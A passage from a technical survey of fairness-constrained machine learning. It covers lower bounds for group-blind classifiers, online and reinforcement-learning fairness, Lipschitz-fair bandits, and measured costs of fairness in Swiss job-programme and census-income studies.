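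To halve the gap, a classifier that uses the group can turn down a few type H people in group 1, which lowers accuracy to 74.9%. A group-blind classifier can only choose how often to accept each type. If it accepts a share h of type H and a share l of type L, its gap is 0.01·(h − l) and its accuracy is 0.50 + 0.25·(h − l). It must therefore halve h − l to halve the gap, which lowers accuracy to 62.5%. The multiplier is 0.25 for the group-aware classifier and 25 for the group-blind one.

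That loss occurs even when the population is known, and learning from a sample adds to it. Consider a second population in which 51% of type H and 49% of type L belong to group 1. Every group-blind classifier has twice the gap there that it has in the first population, so the limit requires h − l to be at most 0.25. With 10,000 records, the two populations are about one standard error apart. A learner that guarantees fairness with 95% probability in both must therefore keep h − l at or below 0.25 in at least 57% of samples from the first. In those samples its accuracy is at most 56.25%, more than six points below that of the best fair group-blind classifier.

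Hou and Zhang prove their lower bound for group-blind rules using two populations, chosen so that moving from one to the other scales every classifier's gap by the same factor. A learner that must satisfy the fairness constraint in the less favourable population leaves slack unused in the other, and each unused unit adds λ to its regret. Standard lower-bound proofs did not work here because the loss from unused slack does not behave like a distance between classifiers.

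No multiplier can exceed 1/δ, since V is concave and accuracy can't rise by more than 1 between zero slack and δ. Group-blind rules can come within a constant factor of this ceiling. In such populations, Hou and Zhang prove that the expected excess risk of any method with the fairness guarantee is at least of order

1/(δ√n) + (n^(−b/(2b+d))/δ)^(1+γ),

plus the usual term for estimating η, up to a constant. Here b is the smoothness of the probability of belonging to each group, given the covariates and a positive label. Halving δ doubles the first term and, with γ = 1, quadruples the second. Once δ is below about n^(−b/(2b+d)), the bound stops shrinking and the loss is a constant. With b = 1 and d = 4, and ignoring constants, this happens at δ = 0.10 for a million records. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take 64 million.

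A tighter limit makes learning harder, even though it leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. Any unused slack then adds more to the regret. Because the classifier compares 2η − 1 with λφ, a large λ also magnifies every error in φ. The boundary between acceptance and rejection can become more irregular too, which makes it harder to estimate.

These losses arise only when the limit is small compared with the gaps that group-blind rules can produce. In the example, no such rule can have a gap above one percentage point, so a five-point limit does not reduce accuracy. If the covariates predicted the group better, with 55% of type H and 45% of type L in group 1, a five-point limit would again halve h − l and reduce accuracy to 62.5%. But the multiplier would be 2.5 instead of 25, so the same error in the estimated gap would reduce accuracy by a tenth as much.

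The distinction matters legally. Hou and Zhang mention the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions, and other rules may likewise forbid different cut-offs for different groups. An institution may still have group data for training and auditing, which is the situation their theory covers. If it must also keep disparities within a strict limit, it faces the group-blind lower bound. A regulator who imposes both requirements could reduce the loss by setting δ well above the error in predicting group membership from the available data. The learner still needs group data to measure and limit the gap, even when the decision can't depend on group membership.

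Hou and Zhang's 2024 simulations allow a comparison of the two cases. They generated five covariates, fitted models to 1,000 records, used another 1,000 to choose λ, and repeated this 100 times. One of their comparisons is with a plug-in rule without a safety margin, from an earlier version of *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The gaps below are differences in acceptance rates among people with a positive label.

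| Classifier and limit | Method | Average gap | 95th percentile of gap | Error rate | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-aware, 0.20 | With margin | 0.121 | 0.192 | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| Group-aware, 0.20 | Plug-in | 0.193 | 0.329 | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Group-aware, 0.08 | With margin | 0.035 | 0.078 | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Group-aware, 0.08 | Plug-in | 0.112 | 0.252 | 17.9% | 16.1% |
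| Group-blind, 0.20 | With margin | 0.131 | 0.198 | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Group-blind, 0.20 | Plug-in | 0.213 | 0.308 | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| Group-blind, 0.08 | With margin | 0.043 | 0.091 | 31.2% | 26.3% |
| Group-blind, 0.08 | Plug-in | 0.097 | 0.202 | 27.2% | 26.3% |

With the margin, the gap stays close to or below the limit in 95% of runs, while under the plug-in rule it often goes far above the limit. The margin lowers accuracy by less than half a point when the classifier may use group membership and by three to four points when it may not.

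In these figures, group-blind excess risk rises only from 3.6 to 4.9 points as the limit tightens from 0.20 to 0.08, although Hou and Zhang describe the growth as sharp. The lowest possible error rate rises by 4.6 points over the same range, so most of the extra error is the cost of fairness, which more data would not reduce. On a much larger census dataset, both kinds of classifier kept nearly the same accuracy at every limit Hou and Zhang tried.

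### Correcting a classifier after training

Hou and Zhang's method trains a model without any fairness constraint and then adjusts it, and is nearly optimal. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), however, shows that correction after training can be highly suboptimal for equalized odds (equal acceptance rates across groups among people with the same label), and concludes that learners must take fairness into account during training.

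This can happen when the class of classifiers is restricted. Suppose 80% of people are in group 1, half of each group has a positive label, and the classifier may use only one of two tests. Test A is always right in group 1 but no better than a coin toss in group 0, so its overall accuracy is 90%. In both groups, Test B is right for 85% of people with each label. A learner trained without a fairness constraint picks A.

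Post-processing A's results cannot make them informative in group 0. Any correction must therefore accept people with positive and negative labels in group 0 at the same rate, and equalized odds requires the same in group 1, so accuracy falls to 50%. Training under the constraint would have selected B, which satisfies equalized odds and is 85% accurate.

The two results are compatible because they start from different predictors. Hou and Zhang correct estimates of η and φ that use all the covariates, and their accuracy guarantee requires these estimates to approach the true values. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* likewise notes that the best unrestricted real-valued predictor can be corrected to the best fair classifier. Problems arise when training has discarded information that the fair rule needs. In policy learning, an agency would face this problem if it fitted a shallow decision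 tree and then tried to make it fair. Correcting the underlying effect estimates before fitting the tree would avoid committing to the wrong covariates.

The paper presents a nearly optimal statistical procedure for training under equalized odds but argues that no efficient algorithm can carry it out in general. It proposes a weaker condition on second moments, such as variances and covariances, that makes learning tractable. Predictions that satisfy this condition can still have unequal error rates after thresholding, for the same reason that equal average effects didn't guarantee equal treatment rates.

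### Regression

With continuous predictions, the trade-off has a simple form when the groups differ by a constant. Suppose the average outcome is h(X) in group 0 and h(X) + g in group 1, with X distributed identically in both. The best predictor whose average predictions differ by at most δ shrinks the difference from g to δ and adds

p_0·p_1·(g − δ)²

to the mean squared error. With equal groups and a difference of 4 dollars in hourly wages, halving the difference in predictions adds 1 to the mean squared error, and removing it adds 4. As with treatment rates, the first half is much cheaper than the second.

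A learner that leaves ε of the slack unused loses about 2·p_0·p_1·(g − δ)·ε more. If it needs a margin of order 1/√n to guarantee that it stays within the limit, this loss is also of order 1/√n. The estimation error of an ordinary linear regression shrinks as 1/n, so in large samples the loss from the margin could exceed the loss from estimating the coefficients. Evgenii Chzhen and Nicolas Schreuder published a minimax framework for the trade-off between risk and fairness in regression in 2022.

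### When the learner sees only one outcome

Lower bounds from classification can apply even when each record shows only one potential outcome, because classification problems are a subset of policy-learning problems. Let Y(1) be 1 if a hidden label is positive and 0 otherwise, and let Y(0) be the reverse. Either potential outcome then reveals the label. Treating someone amounts to predicting a positive label, and welfare equals accuracy. If a fair coin decided the past treatments, a policy learner has exactly the same information as a classifier.

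Therefore, no policy-learning method can beat Zeng and colleagues' lower bound on every population, since none can beat it on all of these. Their bound for treatment-rate limits carries over, including the threshold term, as long as the set of populations includes ones of this kind. The example with types H and L also carries over, so group-blind policies can face the same large losses under a tight treatment-rate limit.

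Hou and Zhang's lower bound covers only people with a positive label. In the translated problem, these are the people with Y(1) > Y(0), who benefit in Kallus and Zhou's sense. The bound doesn't apply to equal opportunity among people with τ > 0, which the unconstrained optimum satisfies automatically.

Part of the distribution-free guarantee also carries over to policies. Step 3 of Hou and Zhang's method applies unchanged to a treatment-rate limit, where it needs no outcomes, but it does need them for a limit on the welfare gap. In an experiment with known propensities and bounded outcomes, weighting gives a valid margin, although the margin grows as the smallest propensity shrinks. In observational data, the learner has to estimate the propensities, and no margin can cover the resulting bias without further assumptions. The problem is worse if some people had no chance of treatment, because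 overlap then fails and a larger sample cannot fix this. For example, a lender that never lent to applicants below a certain score has no repayment records for them.

Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Hou and Zhang prove that policy learners can attain the classification rates. They plausibly can in randomized experiments, where the doubly robust score Γ can serve as a noisy but unbiased substitute for 2Y − 1, though the constants would be larger. In observational studies, the unknown propensities add further error, so the best attainable rate may be slower than in classification. The relevant smoothness also changes, because the learner needs the difference between two outcome functions, which may be smoother than either function alone.

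## Regret when a fair policy is learned while it is in use

So far the learner has had its data in advance. A lender or an agency often has to decide about people as they arrive and learn from the results of its own decisions. In round t the learner chooses a policy π_t, one person arrives, and the learner sees only the outcome of the decision it makes about that person. Over T rounds, regret and violation are the sums

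Regret(T) = Σ [V(δ) − W(π_t)],

Violation(T) = Σ max(Δ(π_t) − δ, 0).

If regret in round t is 1/√t, total regret over T rounds is about 2√T, so a total of order √T corresponds to the usual rate of 1/√n for a fixed sample. Over a million rounds, 2√T is 2,000, or an average of 0.002 per round. When violations are summed, slack in one round can't offset a violation in another. Otherwise a lender could favour one group in odd rounds and the other in even rounds and still appear to comply.

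The limit applies from the first round, when the learner knows nothing about the population, so the only safe policies are those that are fair in every population. When fairness is measured by treatment rates or error rates, these policies accept everyone, reject everyone, or accept each person with the same probability. They are usually poor policies, and rejecting everyone may not produce useful data.

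### Equal error rates with one-sided feedback

A lender finds out whether applicants would repay only if it lends to them. In *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) studied this one-sided feedback under a limit on the difference in false-positive rates between groups. The false-positive rate here is the acceptance rate among people who would not repay. The limit must hold in the population in every round, not just in the lender's records.

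The records can make a fair policy look unfair. Suppose half of the non-repayers in each group have high credit scores, and the lender has so far accepted everyone in group 1 but only people with high scores in group 0. A policy of accepting high scores has a false-positive rate of 50% in both groups. In the records, however, the rate is 50% for group 1 and 100% for group 0, because they include no non-repayers from group 0 with low scores. A lender that used these records to enforce fairness would reject the policy.

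Bechavod and colleagues' algorithm begins by collecting complete data:

1. Accept everyone for the first T₀ rounds, with T₀ of order √T, and see all their labels.
2. Use these labels to estimate the gap of every classifier, and keep the lotteries over at most two classifiers whose estimated gap is within δ plus a margin of order T^(−1/4).
3. In the remaining rounds, choose only among these lotteries. Use a contextual bandit algorithm, which balances decisions that look good against decisions that provide information, and leave every person a small chance of either decision.

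The margin matches the estimation error, because √T records determine a gap to within about 1/√(√T) = T^(−1/4). Two classifiers are enough because there is only one limit. If each classifier is a point on a plot of error against gap, the best permitted mixture lies on an edge of the points' convex hull, so it can be made from the two classifiers at the ends of that edge.

A bandit algorithm needs the loss from each decision, but the lender can't tell whether a rejection was a mistake. Bechavod and colleagues solve this by changing the losses. The loss is 0 for accepting someone who repays, 2 for accepting someone who doesn't, and 1 for any rejection, so the lender can always compute it. Compared with counting errors, this adds 1 to the loss for every non-repayer, whatever the lender decides, so differences in loss between policies stay the same.

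The benchmark is the most accurate lottery with a gap of at most δ. Regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and the logarithm of the number of classifiers, and the gap exceeds δ by at most order T^(−1/4) in any round. Total violation can therefore reach order T^(3/4). A longer first phase reduces the violation but raises regret. For any α between 1/4 and 1/2, the algorithm can achieve regret of order T^(2α) with a violation of order T^(−α) per round. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

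| α | Violation per round | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 63,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, regret grows as fast as the number of rounds, so the guarantee is empty.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. Their proof uses two populations and two useful classifiers, each wrong about 25% of the time. In each population, one classifier has equal false-positive rates across groups and the other has a gap of 4β, where β is the largest gap permitted. Which classifier is fair depends on the population, and telling the populations apart takes on the order of 1/β² rounds. Until then, the learner cannot give either classifier much more than a quarter of the weight, so about half the time it must accept everyone or reject everyone, which is wrong 50% of the time. With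 β = T^(−α), this phase lasts on the order of T^(2α) rounds.

The proof's constants are very small. For β = 0.001 it guarantees only about three such rounds, so the result describes how regret scales, not how large it is. A simpler method, which accepts everyone for T^(2/3) rounds and then commits to the best policy, has regret of order T^(2/3) and a violation of order T^(−1/3). Bechavod and colleagues call this regret suboptimal, but the result also shows that no method with a violation that small can have lower regret, up to logarithmic factors.

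They also remark that a learner generally can't stay within δ and still compete with the best policy within δ. Their lower bound proves this for δ = 0. When δ is fixed above zero and lotteries are allowed, a learner can do both. It accepts everyone for T^(2/3) rounds, which leaves an error of order T^(−1/3) in the estimated gaps, and then tightens the limit by that amount, as in the earlier lottery argument. With high probability it never exceeds δ, and its regret is of order T^(2/3)/δ.

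A treatment-rate limit is easier to learn because the lender sees X and S for every applicant, including those it rejects. If it updates its estimates in every round, the error in round t is of order 1/√t, and a relaxed learner's total violation is of order √T instead of T^(3/4). To keep the violation below β in every round, the lender must still treat everyone alike for about the first 1/β² rounds.

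Accepting everyone is fair by these measures, but it isn't always justifiable. A lender might be willing to make a thousand unscreened loans to gather information, but a court could hardly release a thousand defendants for the same reason.

### Decisions that change people's circumstances

A loan that ends in default lowers the borrower's credit score, which affects later applications. Reinforcement learning deals with sequences of decisions in which earlier ones affect later ones. In the simplest version, each person is in one of finitely many states, such as a credit-score band, and each decision changes the chances of moving to other states. An episode consists of H decisions, and the learner updates its policy over K episodes.

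Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, require equal acceptance rates at each of the H steps, either among all people or among those who are qualified. The benchmark is the policy that earns the highest total reward while maintaining exact parity at every step. After an initial period, the regret and the violation in episode k are each of order k^(−1/3). Their totals over K episodes are therefore each of order K^(2/3), the same combination as α = 1/3 in the table.

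The rate follows from how the algorithm explores. In episode k it accepts people in every state with probability at least k^(−1/3). After k episodes it has tried acceptance in each state about k^(2/3) times, so its estimates are accurate to about 1/√(k^(2/3)) = k^(−1/3). It relaxes the parity limit by roughly this error and adds a bonus to the estimated reward of decisions it has rarely tried. At a rate of k^(−1/3), the violation is about 0.1 after a thousand episodes and 0.01 after a million, ignoring constant factors.

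The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Every state must be reachable from every other in a single step, so a borrower must be able to go from the lowest score to the highest after one loan. The benchmark policy must also give every person some chance of acceptance and some chance of rejection. In a one-step problem, this excludes the threshold policies that are normally best under a parity limit. The optimization problem in each episode is also non-convex, and no known efficient method always solves such problems.

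In a 2022 simulation based on American credit scores, Deng and colleagues' method had smaller fairness violations than a penalty on the squared gap at the same level of reward. The simulation used five score levels and eight decisions per episode.

A learner that already knows one fair policy can avoid violations altogether. *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) limits the difference between the groups' total rewards in an episode to δ. These rewards can differ from the decision-maker's. For example, a lender might maximize profit while the fairness limit applies to the number of loans each group receives. Satija and colleagues assume that the learner starts with a policy whose gap between groups is at most δ₀, a known value strictly below δ.

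Before using a new policy, the learner calculates the largest gap between the two groups' rewards that is consistent with its data. It takes a high estimate for one group and a low estimate for the other, then does the reverse. Suppose the limit is 1 and the estimated rewards are 5.0 and 4.9, each uncertain by 0.3. The gap could be as large as 5.3 − 4.6 = 0.7, so the learner may use the policy. If each estimate were uncertain by 0.5, the gap could be 1.1, and the learner could not use the policy yet. Among the policies that pass, the learner chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the decision-maker's reward. While the data are too poor for this test, it keeps using the starting policy.

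With high probability, no episode violates the limit. Regret against the best policy within δ is of order √K and grows as the starting margin δ − δ₀ shrinks. This improves on the T^(2/3) regret of a learner that explores only at the beginning, because the learner here keeps reducing its safety margin as new data arrive. The result doesn't contradict Bechavod and colleagues' lower bound, since the starting policy's margin rules out δ = 0.

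Finding such a policy may be difficult. Lending to everyone gives both groups the same number of loans, but it doesn't necessarily equalize their incomes or credit scores. Refusing everyone can also be unfair if refusals harm one group more, as in Satija and colleagues' lending example. In their 2023 simulation of that example, the method had almost no violations of the limit, while a comparison method that treated its estimates as exact had lower regret but many violations.

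*Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) replaces the gap with a minimum reward for each group and allows a very large number of overlapping groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 intersections. The benchmark is the lottery over policies that earns the highest total reward while meeting every minimum. The paper approximates this lottery with a game like Agarwal and colleagues'. The constraint player, here called the regulator, uses an optimization routine to find the groups that fall below their minimums, rather than checking every group in turn.

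By the earlier argument for that game, regret against the benchmark is at most 2ν per step, and no group falls short by more than (1 + 2ν)/Λ per step. These bounds apply to the final lottery. The paper defines regret as the regulator's loss relative to the best fixed weights, and a bound on that loss does not limit how unfairly the learner treats people while collecting data.

The average over the lottery can also hide a shortfall if some policies exceed a group's minimum and others miss it. The paper fixes this by counting only shortfalls, so a surplus under one policy cannot offset a deficit under another.

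### Never favouring a worse option

Some fairness constraints compare individuals or options rather than group averages. In *Fairness in Learning*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) study a learner that picks one of k options each round, such as one loan applicant from each of k populations. With high probability, the learner must never be more likely to choose one option than another unless the first has a strictly better expected outcome.

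This fairness constraint causes no loss when the population is known, because always choosing the best option satisfies it. The loss comes entirely from having to learn which option is best. An ordinary learner starts to favour options that look better after a few trials, but a fair learner must choose two options equally often until there is enough data to tell with confidence which is better.

Uncertainty about one pair of options can also affect others. Suppose three options have estimated success rates of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, each with an uncertainty of ±0.06. The data separate the worst from the best, but the middle option could be as good as the best or as bad as the worst. The learner must therefore choose it with the same probability as each of them, so all three get equal probability. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm, FairBandits, chooses uniformly among all options linked to the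 leader by a chain of overlapping intervals, and permanently drops the rest.

Its regret is of order √(k³T), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(kT) without the fairness constraint. For ten options and a million rounds, these are about 32,000 and 3,200. Joseph and colleagues also prove that any fair learner can have constant regret per round for order k³ rounds, whereas an ordinary learner needs only order k rounds to do better. In their construction, the success rates of the k options are spread between 1/3 and 2/3, and neighbours differ by about 1/(3k) or not at all. Distinguishing neighbours takes about k² trials of each option, or k³ rounds. Until then the learner chooses uniformly and loses about 1/6 per round.

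Covariates can make the problem much worse. Suppose an applicant repays exactly when they have every attribute on some unknown list, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no previous default. Joseph and colleagues show that a fair learner may then have constant regret per round for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If outcomes are linear in the covariates, the number of rounds grows only polynomially.

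These results cover the worst possible sequence of applicants. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, instead assume that covariates arrive at random and are the same for all options in a round, as when a video platform decides which creator to show a viewer. They also assume that outcomes are linear, that few viewers are close to indifferent between two options, and that each option is clearly the best for some share of viewers. Their fairness constraint is stricter in one respect, because it must hold in every round for every possible viewer, not just those who arrive.

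Under these conditions, fairness raises regret only from order log T to order log² T. In round t, the learner can separate options that differ by more than about √(log T/t). The logarithm appears because the learner must be right in all T rounds at once. The share of viewers with a smaller difference is of the same order, as is the loss from each of them, so the expected loss in round t is about log T/t. Over T rounds, this adds up to about log² T. Without the fairness constraint, the loss is about 1/t per round and log T in total. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and log² T is about 191. A matching lower bound proves that the extra logarithm is unavoidable.

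Merit-based fairness doesn't limit gaps in acceptance rates between groups. If one group's applicants always have slightly lower expected repayment, a learner can reject all of them and still satisfy the constraint. In 2022, Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proposed a version that compares applicants by their rank within their own group.

### Treatment probabilities that change gradually

A threshold policy can accept one applicant and reject another who is almost identical. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits*, rule this out with a Lipschitz constraint,

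|π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is a chosen distance and each of the d covariates lies between 0 and 1. With L = 2, two people who differ by 0.05 on a single covariate can have treatment probabilities at most ten percentage points apart. A smaller L is a stricter constraint.

Xue and colleagues assume that the treatment effect τ is linear in the covariates, so the unconstrained policy treats everyone on one side of the boundary where τ is zero. The best policy under the Lipschitz constraint makes the same decisions more than 1/L from the boundary, but may have to randomize closer to it.

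For example, suppose the only covariate X is uniform between 0 and 1, and τ(x) = x − 1/2. Treating everyone above 1/2 then gains 0.125 on average. A best permitted policy treats people with probability 1/2 + L·(x − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1. For L of at least 1, its average gain is exactly 1/(24L²) below 0.125.

| L | Cost of fairness | Share of the attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 67% |
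| 1 | 0.0417 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.0104 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.0017 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.3% |

Xue and colleagues prove that the cost is of order 1/L² in general once L is large enough. This is because the share of people affected and their treatment effects are both of order 1/L. The cost of small reductions in a treatment-rate gap is quadratic for the same reason.

The constraint depends only on a known distance, so the learner can check it without data and never has to violate it. Xue and colleagues' algorithm starts with about √T rounds of coin tosses, which any Lipschitz constraint permits, and uses the results to estimate τ. It then assigns a treatment probability π_i to each past person i by solving a linear program:

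maximize Σ τ̂(X_i)·π_i subject to |π_i − π_j| ≤ L·‖X_i − X_j‖ and 0 ≤ π_i ≤ 1.

A formula extends these probabilities to new people without breaking the constraint. The algorithm solves the program again only when the number of rounds has doubled, which is at most 20 times in a million rounds. It needs no further coin tosses because the policy randomizes near the boundary and so keeps producing data on both decisions. This can fail if nobody is near the boundary, for example when covariates take only a few values. For such cases, Xue and colleagues give a second algorithm that favours decisions with uncertain effects.

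### Why the boundary is hard to learn

Both algorithms have regret of order

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)) when d is at least 4,

and of order √T for smaller d, up to logarithmic factors. The benchmark is the best policy that satisfies the same Lipschitz constraint, so the cost of fairness isn't included. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000. The other term is 10,000 for d = 4, about 32,000 for d = 5 and about 215,000 for d = 10, before constants. With d = 5, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times when regret is of order √T.

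The additional term arises because the best policy depends on where people are, and not only on their treatment effects. In the one-covariate example, let q be the treatment probability at the boundary. Raising q helps people just above the boundary, who should get the treatment, and harms people just below it. If L is large and the density of people is g₊ just above the boundary and g₋ just below, the loss is

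[g₊·(1 − q)³ + g₋·q³] / (6L²).

The best q is 1/2 when the densities just above and just below the boundary are equal, and 2/3 when there are four times as many people just above it as just below.

With d covariates, the boundary has d − 1 dimensions, and the balance of people on its two sides can vary along it. The best q then varies too, so the learner has to estimate q as a function on the boundary. Xue and colleagues prove that this function determines the rest of the policy. Away from the boundary, probabilities change as fast as L allows, rising from q until they reach 1 on the side where treatment helps and falling until they reach 0 on the other.

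When d is at least 4, welfare estimates from n past people have a largest error across all such policies of order n^(−1/(d−1)). Summing this over T rounds gives a total of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)). Without the Lipschitz constraint, the learner would need only the d + 1 coefficients of τ, and the density wouldn't matter.

The matching lower bound applies when the distance between two people is the sum of their differences on each covariate. Its proof keeps τ fixed and changes only the density near the boundary. It divides the boundary into about T small regions, each with more people on one side than the other. After T rounds the learner has seen about one person per region, too few to tell which side has more.

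For d up to 3, the lower bound on regret is of order √T. Xue and colleagues treat this as the usual regret from learning a linear effect, but their assumptions also limit the share of people whose effects are near zero. Under such conditions, regret without a fairness constraint can be as low as order log T, the rate Zhang and Wang use for comparison. A strict Lipschitz constraint therefore slows learning in low dimensions as well.

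The regret bounds apply only to strict limits. The lower bound is for L below 1 and the upper bounds are for L below some constant, while the 1/L² cost holds only for L above some constant. In the one-covariate example with L = 0.5, the treatment probability changes by only 0.5 across the population. For q between 0.25 and 0.75, no probability reaches 0 or 1, so welfare is linear in q, with slope equal to the average treatment effect. If this effect is 1/√T or −1/√T, the learner can't reliably tell its sign, and choosing the wrong end of the range loses about 0.5/√T per round, or 0.5·√T in total. With a larger L, welfare is a smooth curve that peaks at the best q, and an error of 1/√t in q loses only about 1/t. This suggests that regret could be much lower under looser limits, although the theorems don't cover them.

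Simulations with up to 32,768 rounds are consistent with this account of the boundary. When the best q was 1/2 everywhere, regret grew roughly as √T, even with four covariates. When the best q varied along the boundary, regret grew as T^0.65, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

Xue and colleagues also ran their algorithm on census records, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, and on employment data. Loosening L from 0.25 to 4 raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% on the census data and from 54.0% to 57.5% on the employment data. These figures include the opening coin tosses, about 4% of rounds, which lower accuracy on the census data by about one percentage point. Both tests reduced the covariates to three dimensions, where the theory predicts no additional term.

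### Lipschitz regret and group parity

The additional regret doesn't necessarily apply under group-parity limits. A limit on the treatment-rate gap restricts two averages, not the difference between every pair of neighbours. If the policy may use group membership, finding the best one requires only the effects and the multiplier λ. With linear effects, this means estimating d + 1 coefficients for each group and one multiplier, instead of a whole function. Group-blind policies can be slow to learn in high dimensions, as in Hou and Zhang's lower bound, but for a different reason and at a different rate.

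A Lipschitz constraint limits the treatment-rate gap to L times the average distance that people in one group would have to move for the two groups to have the same distribution of covariates. If that distance is 0.1 and L is 2, the gap is at most 0.20. When the groups are far apart, the bound allows a very large gap even though the policy treats similar people similarly.

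## Measured costs of fairness and disputes over what they show

The cost of fairness in a real programme depends on how treatment effects vary within and between groups, which must be estimated from data. A useful way to judge whether a measured loss is large is to compare it with the gain from targeting, which is the welfare of the best unconstrained policy minus the welfare of the best policy that treats everyone alike. Treating everyone alike satisfies any limit on differences in treatment rates between groups, so when the population is known, the welfare loss from such a limit cannot exceed this gain.

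### Job programmes in Switzerland

In 2025, Bearth and colleagues analysed records of 64,262 people aged 24 to 55 who registered as unemployed in German-speaking Switzerland in 2003. The possible treatments were vocational, computer and language courses, job-search help, an employment programme, and no programme. They measured welfare as months in work over the 31 months after the programme started. The policies were decision trees with three levels of splits on age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree.

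Bearth and colleagues aimed to make the assigned programme independent of gender and nationality, which together define four groups. They measured unfairness with Cramér's V, which is 0 when programme and group are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. They also tried two later outcome windows, because people have less time to look for work while they are on a course. The table gives months in work, with V in brackets.

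| Outcome window | Computer course for everyone | Tree using gender and nationality | Tree without them | Fairness-adjusted tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–31 | 17.873 (0) | 17.909 (0.459) | 17.882 (0.266) | 17.882 (0.077) |
| Months 13–24 | 7.734 (0) | 7.795 (0.263) | 7.782 (0.379) | 7.776 (0.016) |
| Months 20–31 | 7.756 (0) | 7.878 (0.252) | 7.872 (0.354) | 7.860 (0.029) |

Over the full period, the adjusted tree yields 0.027 fewer months of work per person than the tree that uses gender and nationality, a loss of less than one day. Because these trees assign people only to vocational or computer courses, V can be converted into percentage points. The standard deviation of the four groups' rates of assignment to vocational courses falls from about 18 points to 3.

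The loss looks larger when compared with the gain from targeting. Sending everyone to a computer course is perfectly fair and gives only 0.036 months less than the best tree, so the adjusted tree loses three-quarters of the gain from targeting. In the later windows, targeting adds more and the fairness adjustment removes a smaller share of that gain, 31% in months 13–24 and 15% in months 20–31.

Bearth and colleagues mostly compare the adjusted tree with the tree that omits gender and nationality, and they find that the adjustment hardly lowers employment. But omitting those characteristics had already lowered employment. In both later windows it also raised V, because the tree relied more on the remaining characteristics, which were proxies for group membership.

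The average difference between these two trees is near zero, but there are also sizeable changes for individuals. Of the 11,860 people in the evaluation sample, 577 lose an average of 1.4 months of predicted employment and 595 gain an average of 1.3 months. Both sets are older than the rest of the sample and had earned about 27,000 francs before unemployment, compared with 44,000 for everyone else. The adjustment therefore mainly moves places among people who were already in a weak position.

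Bearth and colleagues report no standard errors for months in work. The gains and losses just described imply a standard error of at least 0.004 months for the difference between the two trees, so differences of a few thousandths in the table can't be distinguished from noise. Errors in the predictions add to this uncertainty. The same causal forest (a machine-learning model of treatment effects) supplies the scores for both choosing and evaluating the trees. If it smooths away real differences between people, it will understate both the gain from targeting and the cost of fairness.

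The study also leaves out capacity limits. Every learned policy assigns everyone to a programme, whereas caseworkers assigned only about a quarter of people. If places were scarce, the groups would compete for them, and the cost of fairness could be quite different.

### Income prediction on census data

The most complete published trade-off curve among these studies comes from classification. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Adult, a benchmark dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their classifier used age, years of education and weekly working hours, with separate thresholds for men and women. They measured unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes.

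| Permitted gap | Actual gap | Accuracy | Accuracy lost per point of gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.135 | 0.808 | – |
| 0.12 | 0.115 | 0.807 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.805 | 0.10 |
| 0.08 | 0.074 | 0.803 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.800 | 0.15 |
| 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.797 | 0.15 |
| 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.794 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.791 | 0.15 |

Tightening the limit from 0.14 to zero lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The average price is 0.12 points of accuracy per point of gap, or about 12 more errors per 10,000 people. The last column shows the price rising as the gap closes, as the quadratic approximation predicts. In fact, the curve

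accuracy = 0.8113 − 0.40·(0.226 − δ)²

reproduces all eight accuracy figures to three decimals. It implies that the limit would stop binding at a gap of about 0.23 and that closing the whole gap costs about two points of accuracy. That part is extrapolation, since the table stops at 0.14, and other smooth curves would fit eight rounded numbers equally well.

Reducing the permitted gap between groups from 0.14 to zero lowers the classifier's accuracy by two points, which is more than a third of its advantage over predicting a low income for everyone. That uniform prediction has no gap and is right about 76% of the time, because about 76% of people in the data earn $50,000 or less.

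The published standard deviations, at most 0.001 for accuracy, come from repeating the training and do not include the sampling error from having a limited number of people in the data. The usual test set has about 16,000 people. Even if the strictest and loosest classifiers gave different predictions for one in five of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.35 percentage points. The total loss of accuracy is therefore clearly real, but the difference between adjacent rows may not be.

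The learning method also affects the measured cost. Zeng and colleagues tested a competing method that adds a smoothed fairness penalty during training. It had an accuracy of 0.784 at a gap of 0.039, while their own method reached 0.797 at a gap of 0.033. An analyst who used only the weaker method would have counted the 1.3 percentage points of lost accuracy as a cost of fairness, although a better method recovers them.

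### Supervised release and food benefits

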